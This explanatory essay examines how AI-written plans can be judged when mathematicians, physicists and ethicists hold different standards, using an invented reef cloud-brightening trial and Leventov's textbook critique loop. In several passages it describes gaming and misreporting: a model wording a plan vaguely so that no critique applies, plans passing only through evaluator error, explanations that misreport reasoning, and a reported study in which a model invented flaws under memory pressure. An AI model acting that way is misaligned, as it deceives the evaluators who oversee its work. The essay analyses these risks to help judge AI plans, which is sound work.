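# Setting standards for judging AI-generated plans when experts disagree

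## The problem of judging a plan by disciplines that disagree

AI systems now write plans as well as answers, and these plans include research proposals, engineering designs, and policies with their justifications. Someone has to decide whether such a plan is good enough to act on. Tests can sometimes check a computer program, and software can check every step of a formal proof. But a plan for acting in the world usually rests on a mix of mathematical, empirical and moral claims. Experts on different kinds of claims have different standards for what counts as enough support, and experts in the same field also disagree about this.

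Some vocabulary is needed. A *plan* means a proposed course of action together with the argument that it will work and may be done. The *evaluator* is the person, group or AI model that judges whether the plan is good enough. A *standard* is what an evaluator requires before accepting a claim, an argument or a plan, and a plan is *sound* if it meets the stated standard. (Logicians use "sound" more narrowly, for a valid argument with true premises.)

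### The critic and Alice

Two AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes and Roman Leventov, ran into this problem in May 2023 while discussing a design by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines the design, which has six modules, three of which matter here. An actor proposes sequences of actions. A world model predicts the states of the world that would result from each sequence. A cost module turns the prediction into a single number, the agent's discomfort, and the actor searches for the sequence that minimizes this number.

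The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Engineers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, which covers such things as damage to the agent, and learning never changes it. The critic learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a later exposition of the design, changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. The critic therefore seems the natural place to put human standards of judgement, but Meta AI admitted that it had not yet defined exactly how to train it.

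Byrnes (2023) argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make an agent built on LeCun's design controllable or kind. Leventov suggested in reply that the agent's critic could contain many separate components, each trained to judge whether a plan shows the discipline of one field, such as foundational philosophy, mathematics, epistemology, ethics, physics, game theory or psychology. He wrote that perhaps the biggest problem was that "humans themselves are not aligned on these disciplines". He also doubted whether a network could learn an abstract discipline by imitating labelled examples.

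Byrnes answered by imagining that only one person's opinion counts, that of an opinionated human named Alice who thinks she knows what it means for a plan to show the discipline of philosophy or physics. Even without disagreement, he said, "I still would have no idea what code to write".

Byrnes removed the disagreement by stipulation, which nobody can do outside a thought experiment, so his reply does not show that disagreement is harmless. It does show that Leventov had treated two separate problems as one. Choosing Alice as the judge settles whose verdict counts, but not how a machine can reach that verdict without her.

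### A trial over a reef

An example based on a real technique, marine cloud brightening, helps show how the disciplines are involved. The Centre for Climate Repair's *Marine Cloud Brightening* describes the technique as spraying small droplets of seawater into the air. The droplets evaporate and leave salt crystals, which act as extra nuclei for cloud droplets. A cloud made of many small droplets is whiter and reflects more sunlight. Researchers at the University of Manchester are considering the technique for places such as the Great Barrier Reef, but expect to run their first outdoor tests in 2028 at the earliest, according to Exame's *Cientistas estudam usar sal para 'clarear' nuvens e reduzir calor na Terra* (2026).

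The plan itself is invented, and so are the reef, the towns and every number in it. Someone asks an AI model how to protect a coral reef from next summer's heat, and the model proposes one season of cloud brightening over it. The proposal rests on four claims:

- M (mathematics): if the equations of the climate model hold, the spraying will cool the water over the reef by at least half a degree. The AI supplies a proof.
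- P (physics): the climate model fits the clouds over this particular reef.
- C (chance): in 6 of 200 runs of the model, catches in the surrounding waters fall badly, and one may read this as a 3 per cent probability of harm.
- E (ethics): it is permissible to impose that remaining risk on the five fishing towns nearby, although two of them have not consented.

A mathematician can check M without observing a cloud, but checking P requires observation, and small details may matter. Exame reports that salt particles that are too large can take up too much moisture, and that very small ones may not have the desired effect on the cloud. For C, the 200 runs differ because the modellers varied the settings, so it is not obvious that a count of runs gives the probability of anything happening at sea. For E, better measurement could change the estimate of the risk, but it could not settle whether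 two unwilling towns have to bear it.

The claims also depend on one another. If P fails, the proof in M still holds but no longer applies to this reef. The 3 per cent in E comes from C, which uses runs of the model that P supports. A strong result on one claim therefore cannot make up for a failure on another. *MECA* (2026), an AI system that constructs mathematical conjectures, includes a similar precaution. One critic audits correctness and looks for counterexamples, another audits novelty and value, and the system normally keeps all four of its ratings separate so that a pass on one cannot hide a blocking defect in another. It is a small, working system similar to Leventov's critic with many components, but in a field where at least half of the evaluation has an agreed method.

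C and E have no such method. Both are *conceptual questions*, which have no accessible correct answer and no agreed way of finding one, but on which arguments can still make progress. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) gives free will and the truth of utilitarianism as examples. It also distinguishes the *bottom-line conclusion*, the final answer to the disputed question, from the individual arguments for or against it. The conclusion may be out of reach, but people can still evaluate a single argument, and more easily with the existing arguments and theories in view. In judging E, an ethicist who has no idea whether the towns' consent is decisive may still notice that the AI has counted the two silent towns as willing in its argument.

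### The exemplary actor

Leventov (2023) answered the request for code with a procedure, described in *An LLM-based "exemplary actor"*. The procedure takes a description of a situation and relies on three ingredients. The first is a very capable large language model (an AI system that learns from text to produce text) that can process hundreds of thousands of tokens, or word fragments, at once. Leventov imagined a model at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-6. The second is a set of narrow tools, such as a computation engine and a knowledge base. The third is a set of approved textbooks on the best current theories in philosophy, mathematics, physics, game theory, rationality, ethics and other fields.

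1. The model drafts a plan, with an explanation of why the plan is optimal.
2. It loads one textbook alongside the plan and writes a critique of the plan from the standpoint of that textbook's theory.
3. A check follows. If the critique is "forced", meaning artificial, or too insubstantial, the procedure discards it and goes on to the next textbook.
4. If the critique survives, the model revises the plan and its explanation to take account of it.
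5. After the last textbook the procedure starts again at the first. It ends, and returns the latest plan, when a whole pass through the shelf has prompted no revision.

Leventov wanted to train an agent of LeCun's type on the resulting plans. The agent would then need no separate cost module.

Loading a textbook into the model is appealing because the objections it produces improve the plan. With the physics textbook, the model might flag that nobody has measured the clouds over the reef, and add a month of measurements before any spraying. With a statistics textbook, it might flag the 3 per cent. Alice's judgement, which Byrnes could not turn into code, has become a text that a model can read, which is an advance on "a host of separate components".

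### Why the loop need not stop

Let *R*ᵢ(*p*) be the plan that results when the model criticises and revises plan *p* using textbook *i*. If no critique survives the check, *R*ᵢ(*p*) = *p*. The procedure stops only when it reaches a plan for which *R*ᵢ(*p*) = *p* for every *i*, meaning that no textbook on the shelf leads the model to change it. If no such plan exists, the procedure never stops.

Suppose the shelf holds two ethics textbooks. According to the welfare book, one ought to choose the option with the best expected balance of good over harm. According to the consent book, nobody may expose people to a serious risk that they have not accepted. Suppose also that the trial can either cover the whole reef or leave out the waters near the two unwilling towns, and that covering the whole reef saves enough extra coral to have the higher expected welfare. The first draft covers the whole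 reef. The model finds no objection to it using the welfare book, but finds a good one using the consent book and cuts out the disputed waters. On the next pass, it uses the welfare book to raise an equally good objection, that the plan now gives up a large benefit to avoid a small expected harm, and puts the waters back. The consent objection then applies again, and the cycle repeats.

The first pass changes the plan once and every later pass changes it twice, so the condition for stopping is never met. Leventov expects that an ethical actor will sometimes find only inaction acceptable. Although the consent book would allow calling off the trial, this does not help, because the lost coral counts against inaction under the welfare book.

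The model might offer the two towns compensation and ask them again, and if they agreed, the plan could meet the standards of both books. Or it might word the plan so vaguely that neither critique clearly applies. The loop would stop in both cases, so no one could tell from that alone which had happened.

Experiments with revision loops suggest that the trouble lies in the conflict rather than in revision itself, because one model applying one fixed standard settles quickly, at least on matters of style. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, always with the instruction to improve the writing and leave the content alone. With the randomness of the model's output set to its minimum, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.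 At the default setting, 94 per cent did so at some point in the ten rounds.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models several requirements to meet in the same text, such as an exact word count and certain phrases to keep. After each draft, a program correctly listed every remaining violation. All the requirements could be met together, because the researchers either took them from texts people had written or supplied a human answer that met them. Within eight revisions, the weakest model succeeded in 17.4 per cent of cases on average and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 99.8 per cent. In failed runs, models often returned to an earlier draft, word for word. Weak models can therefore keep repeating themselves even when a solution exists, though the best ones hardly ever do. But a better model will not solve the reef plan's problem, because no text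 can satisfy both ethics books on the terms given.

Engineers who build such loops mostly just cap the number of rounds. *SciDER* (2026), a system for automating research on scientific data, ends its loop when the critic passes the work or, by default, after two retries, a limit meant to prevent "pathological reject cycles". *AstroReview* (2025), which reviews and refines proposals for telescope time, stops after three rounds, or sooner if the new draft closely resembles the last one and its score has risen by less than a point. These are sensible ways to save computing time, but neither limit on rounds has anything to do with soundness. On the reef, a limit would let the order of the books on the shelf decide whether consent outranks welfare. If the consent book is last, a loop stopped at the end of any pass returns the smaller trial, and swapping the two books makes it return the larger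 one.

### The check for forced critiques

Leventov included the check so that the procedure would converge. A language model will generally produce a critique when asked for one, so without some filter the revisions could continue indefinitely over minor points. But he does not say what makes a critique forced or who decides whether it is.

The risk he was guarding against is real. *The Memory Trap* (2026) includes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 assessed a sound business argument. With nothing in its memory, the model called the argument reasonable if a little vague, praised the writer for rejecting a false dichotomy, and never asserted a flaw in ten trials. The researchers then had it assess the same argument with saved notes from earlier conversations in which a user had wanted harsh criticism. It asserted a flaw with all ten notes, and in the example they print, it called the move it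 had praised a straw man. Telling a model to criticise a plan from the standpoint of a textbook pushes it in the same direction, though less strongly. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) cites similar findings about AI reviewers of scientific papers, which noticed problems that humans had missed but were overly critical about minor points.

An evaluator therefore has to separate the real objections from the manufactured ones, and it will apply a standard of its own. It will dismiss the fishing towns' complaint as a quibble if that standard is too strict, and the loop will keep running if it is too lax. In the reef case, the evaluator could even make the procedure stop by declaring one of the two ethics critiques manufactured, which would settle a dispute in moral philosophy during a step that looks routine.

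One can at least make this judge explicit. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a scheme for checking computer code in which a reviewer model lists flaws and a critic model disputes them until the two agree on a list. The main model edits the code only after they agree. The process ends only when the reviewer finds no flaw at first reading and the critic agrees at once. This is more transparent than an undefined check, and it probably works well enough for code, since there are often tests to run at the end. For the reef plan, it would bring back the old difficulty, because a reviewer loyal to the consent book and a critic loyal to the welfare book would not agree at first reading on any version.

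### Textbooks that do not yet exist

Leventov would not use the two ethics books together to judge a plan. He assumes that the theories used are "reasonably harmonised with each other", each constraining the others so tightly that it would be hard to change one alone. He acknowledges that no such set of theories exists. In most of the fields he lists, he writes, the best current theories are either very unsatisfactory or not harmonised, and he names ethics and consciousness as fields with no satisfactory scientific theory. He leaves the harmonising to scientists at the AI companies, with help from the same powerful language model.

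This means the procedure can only apply an agreement that people would first have to reach, which Leventov had called perhaps the biggest problem. He has a reason for thinking people could reach one in ethics. In *Scientism vs people* he argues that every legal or religious code contains contradictions that a malicious user could exploit, so a powerful AI will need a precise, scientific account of ethics, perhaps one about reducing suffering, technically defined. He adds that most people do not share this outlook and that he is not very certain of it himself.

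The point about contradictions is good, and the reef example illustrates it. But a shelf can become consistent either because someone discovers that the consent book was wrong or because someone removes it. The loop would stop in both cases, and a person in one of the two unwilling towns would want to know which had happened.

### Whose standard, how stated, how applied

The exchange mixes three questions that need separate answers: whose standard should decide, how to state that standard so that someone other than its owner could use it, and how to get an evaluator to apply it properly to plans its owner has never seen.

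Byrnes's Alice settles by fiat whose standard to use, but not how to state or apply it. Leventov would state the standard in approved textbooks, which implicitly leaves the choice of standard to whoever approves them. To apply it, he assumes that a model that keeps criticising and revising its plan against a textbook will end up with a plan that conforms to the textbook's theory. He calls this assumption non-trivial and lists it among his open problems. Criticism in words may be too imprecise to bring an elaborate plan into line with a theory. The explanation that comes with the plan may also misreport the reasoning that produced it, in which case the critiques would correct the explanation rather than the plan. And a search through many candidate plans may find one that passes only because the evaluator makes a mistake.

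Leventov cares so much about application because of how he understands a plan. In an earlier essay, *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, he describes a plan as an alternating sequence of predicted states of the world and actions, *s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂, *a*₂ and so on. On that view, two parties who both want a living reef can still disagree about every predicted state. They may differ on whether the cloud will brighten, how likely the catch is to fall, or whether a town that lost its catch has been wronged or was only unlucky.

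Answering one of the three questions can leave the others open. Suppose everyone concerned agrees to judge claim E by the consent book, and someone writes its rule in one line: no serious risk to a town without that town's consent. That settles whose standard applies and how it reads. But if one town's council votes for the trial and the owners of its fishing boats sign a petition against it, two evaluators who both accept the rule as written can still disagree about whether the town has consented.

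## What mathematicians and physicists accept, and where they split

Mathematicians and physicists hold to stricter standards than experts in most fields, but they still disagree about what meets them. They may therefore disagree about claims M and P of the reef plan, even though proof and experiments make those claims look easier to judge than whether a town has consented. A more careful evaluator could settle a disagreement in which one side has overlooked a mistake, but not one in which the two sides want different things from a proof or a measurement.

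### Formal and published proofs

A *formal proof* is a list of statements in an artificial language. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules, so a computer can check the list without interpreting the statements. Published proofs are usually much shorter because mathematicians leave out steps they expect a trained reader to supply. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long. The formal version that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote in 2026 runs to about 13 million lines of code, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026).

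A published proof could count as valid if someone could expand it into a formal one. But people rarely do this, so a reader has to judge whether the missing steps are routine or hide a gap. A short argument from calculus shows how readers can differ. For positive *x* and every *k* other than −1, the function (*x*ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(*k* + 1) has the derivative *x*ᵏ. As *k* approaches −1, *x*ᵏ approaches 1/*x*, and the function approaches ln *x*, the natural logarithm. Therefore the derivative of ln *x* is 1/*x*.

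The conclusion is true, and so is every sentence before the "therefore". But the last step depends on the derivatives of a family of functions approaching the derivative of the family's limit. This fails for some families, and the argument includes no reason why it holds for this one. Readers who know that it does hold may see a harmless omission, while others may see a gap in the only step that needed care.

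*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research-active mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it kept to their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so at least part of the disagreement comes from what mathematicians require of a proof, rather than from some of them missing a flaw.

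In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that colleagues might judge the unusual ones differently. This is fairly reassuring for ordinary mathematics, but less so for AI-written mathematics, which often looks nothing like a typical proof.

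Mathematicians also want more from a proof than validity, and they may agree even less about these other qualities. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein had mathematicians assess one proof for its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility, and found widespread disagreement on all four. *As Thurston Says* reports that 112 mathematicians judged how well twenty adjectives described the proof, which came from a book of famously neat proofs. One group rated it beautiful, precise and useful. Another found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and a third rated it low on everything. Neither research area nor career stage accounted for the groups.

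However, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, found extremely high agreement among 38 mathematicians about which of several proofs of the same proposition explained it best. This may be partly because the mathematicians compared proofs with each other, which is probably easier to do consistently than rating a single proof on a scale.

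### The abc conjecture

Experts can also disagree for years about whether a proof exists. The best-known case concerns the abc conjecture, which relates addition to prime factors. The *radical* of a whole number *n*, written rad(*n*), is the product of its distinct prime factors, so rad(12) = 2 × 3 = 6. Take positive whole numbers *a* and *b* with no common factor, and let *c* = *a* + *b*. The conjecture is that, for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples satisfy *c* > rad(*abc*)¹⁺ᵋ. Some triples do have *c* greater than the radical, such as 3 + 125 = 128, where the only primes involved are 2, 3 and 5 and the radical is therefore 30.

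In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that claimed to prove the conjecture using a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory. The interim report of Project LANA (2026), a group trying to check the theory by computer, recounts what followed. Many outside experts could not work out where the key points of the argument were. In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix discussed the argument with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi for several days in Kyoto. They then published a report describing a serious defect in the third paper, in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki answered that they had simplified the theory by treating certain objects as identical when the theory has to keep them apart.

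A peer-reviewed journal accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. This persuaded few of the doubters, and Mochizuki's position as the journal's chief editor did not help, according to the blog post *Latest on abc*. Joshi (2025) has since taken a third position, claiming in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that the Scholze–Stix objections fail, that Mochizuki's work is incomplete without Joshi's own papers, and that the two bodies of work together establish the conjecture. Most of the field still regards the conjecture as open, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*.

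Project LANA has made the most progress on the dispute but has not settled it. Its members include Hoshi and Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had spent years trying to verify the proof and said in 2020 that opinion had hardly moved since 2018. By February 2026 the group had narrowed the problem to the single question of whether two routes through the theory's constructions arrive at the same object, allowing for certain ambiguities the theory permits. As far as the group can tell, the papers do not contain a fully written proof for this step.

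The group still gives no verdict. Its official statement of July 2026, ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), leaves open whether the mathematics has a gap or the group's own members have not understood it deeply enough. Mochizuki's side has drafted computer code for the disputed step, but Project LANA reports that the code still contains many "black boxes", parts that nobody has filled in. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents such code as a means of communication as well as verification. That seems right, because after fourteen years the two sides have a question that both can write down.

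Peer review was supposed to decide the matter, but the journal and the leading critics, all qualified to judge, reached opposite conclusions about the same paper. Anyone who had appointed either as sole evaluator would have received a clear answer and no warning that the other would have disagreed.

### What a proof assistant settles

Both sides hope for help from Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write formal proofs. A small part of the software, the *kernel*, checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. The precaution is worth taking, since Mereja reports that in the summer of 2026 a kernel bug briefly let through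 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem.

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis says where the zeta function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge shared no prose version because his attempts to get one from Claude came to over 250,000 pages. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct.

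According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Computers can do the last three checks. The first depends on people, because no program can compare a formal sentence with what mathematicians have meant by the hypothesis since 1859. In this case, experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there.

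Formal statements can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0. So the statement "*n* − 1 is less than *n* for every natural number *n*" is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, because 0 − 1 equals 0 there. A worse problem arises when a theorem's assumptions contradict one another. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion, even though the theorem applies to nothing.

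Even a correct proof of the right statement does not meet every standard. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

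### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Riemann proof was entirely formal. OpenAI had released a more mixed collection of 722 manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model, on 6 October 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

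The rest needed human readers, and problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two that relied on it. It also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says that OpenAI identified the error, while Infobae, relaying *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

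Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, among those without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, Infobae reports. That would help in judging the results without a Lean proof. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 of the model's attempts were wrong and that 1 in 100 of these fooled whoever selected the papers. Then 30 of the published proofs would be false, and a reader who saw only the published proofs could not estimate that number.

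Other complaints had nothing to do with correctness. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than others did. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that one result, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, would win a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

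These judgements hardly contradict each other. Kontorovich was praising a theorem and Bauerschmidt was criticising a piece of writing, and an excellent theorem can be written up in a way that people don't want to read.

### Rigour and understanding

In the 1990s, mathematicians had argued about the opposite situation, in which insight arrives without proof. In *"Theoretical Mathematics"* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn accepted that speculation moves mathematics forward, but thought it harmful when people present it as finished work. Others cannot safely build on the result, and they have little reason to complete the proof because whoever announced it already has the credit. Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label speculative work clearly and leave much of the credit for whoever supplied the rigorous proof. One of their examples was William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem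 about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a full proof.

Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians ought to ask how they advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. Early in his career he had proved many results about structures called foliations, and then watched other mathematicians leave the subject. He had published what was true without teaching them the way of thinking they needed to continue. With the later theorem, he concentrated on teaching people how to think about the subject. He also believed that mathematics is reliable mostly because people think critically about ideas, and much less because they formally check arguments.

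Thurston's reply answers the charge that he had blocked others' progress, but people outside the circle he taught cannot inspect the way of thinking its members share. In the abc dispute, for example, a small group says it understands a proof, and most other experts say they do not. With Jaffe and Quinn's labels, outsiders would at least know how much of the work they can rely on.

Events have gone against Thurston on reliability. The Riemann proof is about as certain as a proof can be, although Quanta Magazine predicted on the day of its release that mathematicians would probably accept it before anyone fully understood it. His point about understanding has held up better. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* cites Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, on the "penumbra" of a proof, the surrounding knowledge that an author gains from failed attempts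 and that shows which steps matter. It also reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University has condensed one of OpenAI's 49-page arguments to half a page. Somebody had to understand the argument to shorten it that way, though Lean could have certified the long version without that understanding.

### Five sigma

Particle physicists have a numerical threshold for announcing a discovery. They calculate the probability that random variation alone, with no new effect, would produce a signal at least as strong as the one they saw. They usually express this probability, the *p-value*, in *sigma*, or standard deviations, which measure the typical size of random variation. As *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) explains, three sigma (a p-value of 0.0013) counts by convention as "evidence" and five sigma as a "discovery". The p-value at five sigma is about 1 in 3.5 million.

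*Higgs in a box* (2022) warns that this is not the probability that the discovery is false, although people often read it that way. Suppose physicists look for a new particle in 1,000 places, and only one place has a particle, which is certain to show up. At three sigma, they should also expect about 1.3 false signals from the other 999 places. A three-sigma signal would then be more likely false than real, even though its p-value is 0.0013.

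This is largely why physicists chose such a demanding threshold. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the threshold to the 1960s, when researchers were searching large amounts of data for new particles without knowing where they would appear. If researchers search 1,000 places and there is nothing to find in any of them, the chance of at least one three-sigma signal is still about 73 per cent. At five sigma, it is about 3 in 10,000.

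*Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives another reason: researchers may have underestimated sigma itself. A faulty calibration or a wrong assumption about the background can cause this, and such *systematic errors* do not shrink with more data. If the true sigma is twice the estimate, a five-sigma result is really a 2.5-sigma result.

Not all physicists like the rule. The 2013 paper on the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox argues against using the same threshold for every claim, because more extraordinary claims should need stronger evidence. It also says that many physicists no longer know why the rule exists. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, reviews the arguments for and against the rule and asks whether a more nuanced criterion would be better.

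### The mass of the W boson

The threshold can settle little when the doubt concerns systematic error. For example, in 2022 the CDF Collaboration used data from the Tevatron collider near Chicago to measure the mass of the W boson, a particle involved in some kinds of radioactive decay. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, ties this mass to other quantities that physicists have measured, so an accurate measurement tests the theory. The collaboration published a value of 80,433.5 million electronvolts, with an uncertainty of 9.4. The Standard Model prediction was 80,357, with an uncertainty of 6. The gap is 76.5 and the combined uncertainty is √(9.4² + 6²), or about 11.2, so the result is nearly seven sigma from the prediction.

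CDF's result was well above the threshold, but physicists did not give up the Standard Model. Other experiments had found lower values. In 2024 the CMS Collaboration at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced a value of 80,360.2 with an uncertainty of 9.9, very close to the prediction and almost as precise as CDF's figure.

The two experiments therefore contradict each other. Their results differ by 73.3, and if their errors are independent the combined uncertainty is about 13.7. That puts them more than five sigma apart, too far for random variation to be a believable explanation. At least one of the teams must have a systematic error that its stated uncertainty does not cover, perhaps in how it calibrated its detector or modelled the production of the particles. The CMS result makes it more likely that the error is CDF's, but physicists can only find out where it is by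 going through the analyses.

### Support without experiment

The two W boson teams at least agree that measurement should decide. With string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, physicists disagree about even that, because nobody knows how to test the theory directly with a practicable experiment. The philosopher Richard Dawid argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that such a theory can still earn support when physicists have searched hard for an alternative without finding one, when earlier theories with the same kind of backing have gone on to pass experimental tests, and when the theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain.

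The argument from missing alternatives starts from the fact that if a theory has few rivals, it is more likely to be right, and a long search for rivals is more likely to find none. An empty search is therefore some evidence for the theory. Suppose that "few rivals" and "many rivals" are equally likely at the start. Suppose also that the theory has a 50 per cent chance of being right in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, and that a search has a 90 per cent chance of finding no rivals in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. An empty search then raises the theory's chance of being right from 30 per cent to about 36 per cent.

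The gain is small and depends on a good search. If nearly everyone who might have found a rival was working on string theory, the search would be about as likely to find none whether there were many rivals or few. If that likelihood is 90 per cent in both cases, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

George Ellis and Joe Silk objected to the whole approach in *Defend the Integrity of Physics* (2014). They argued that past theories have been elegant and wrong, and that physicists who excuse a theory from testing because it explains a lot put the credibility of science at risk. They would ask a theory's supporters what observation would persuade them to abandon it, and would not call the theory scientific if the supporters could not name one.

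The two sides are closer than they may seem, because Dawid does not propose abandoning experiments. He is mostly describing how confident physicists can reasonably be while they wait for a test, and his argument holds up for that purpose. Ellis and Silk are asking when a theory should be accepted, and a rise from 30 to 36 per cent is far too little to justify that.

### Judging claims M and P

If the AI supplies its proof of M in Lean and several independent kernels accept it, nobody needs to check the steps, but somebody still has to read the theorem. The formal version might state the promised half a degree of cooling as a seasonal average. The proof could then be correct even if the water cools by only a tenth of a degree in the hottest week, when the coral is most likely to die. A mathematician might not notice this, so someone who knows about reefs should read the definitions too. They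 should also ask for one realistic set of conditions that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, to rule out a theorem that applies to nothing.

Whether anyone needs to understand the proof depends on how closely the trial will follow the plan. The kernel's check is enough if the crew sprays exactly as the theorem assumes, but if half the pumps break down, someone has to know which parts of the proof depended on them.

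The five-sigma rule would be the wrong standard for P, because it exists to stop physicists from announcing new effects too readily. The reef plan needs an existing model to be right, and a stricter threshold makes a wrong model harder to reject. Suppose the model predicts that the clouds over the reef reflect 50 per cent of the sunlight, but they actually reflect 40 per cent, and a month of measurements has an uncertainty of 4 percentage points. The result will typically lie about 2.5 sigma from the prediction, so someone who rejects a model only at five sigma would keep this one and start spraying.

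The AI might also argue that no other model accounts for the clouds as well. This is Dawid's argument, and it would be weak unless someone had seriously tried other cloud models on this reef. Ellis and Silk's question is more useful. Before anyone takes a measurement, the AI should have to say which readings would make it withdraw P, and a physicist should check that the instruments are precise enough to produce those readings.

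## What philosophers and ethicists accept, and where they split

Claim E of the reef plan is that it is permissible for the trial to put five fishing towns at risk. An evaluator has only the AI's argument for this, because nobody can prove it in Lean or test it with instruments at sea. Part of claim C, the step from a count of model runs to a probability, also rests on argument alone. Philosophers agree fairly well on how to look for faults in an argument, but much less on which conclusions to accept.

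### How philosophers judge an argument

Suppose the AI argues for E like this:

1. An action is permissible if its expected benefit, counting everyone, is greater than its expected harm.
2. The trial's expected benefit is greater than its expected harm.
3. Therefore the trial is permissible.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise, and a philosopher would probably challenge premise 1 by looking for a counterexample. One possible counterexample is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Premise 1 seems to permit the killing. An imaginary case like this, called a *thought experiment*, lets philosophers fix all the facts so that only the principle is in doubt.

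Someone who likes premise 1 can accept that the surgeon may kill the visitor, which philosophers call biting the bullet. They can also amend the premise to forbid using a person as a means to help others. The amended premise still permits the trial, because a lost catch would be a side effect. But it also permits a factory to poison a village well as a side effect, if the factory does enough good. Keeping a principle usually means accepting an unwelcome implication like this somewhere else, and much of the skill in philosophy is finding those implications.

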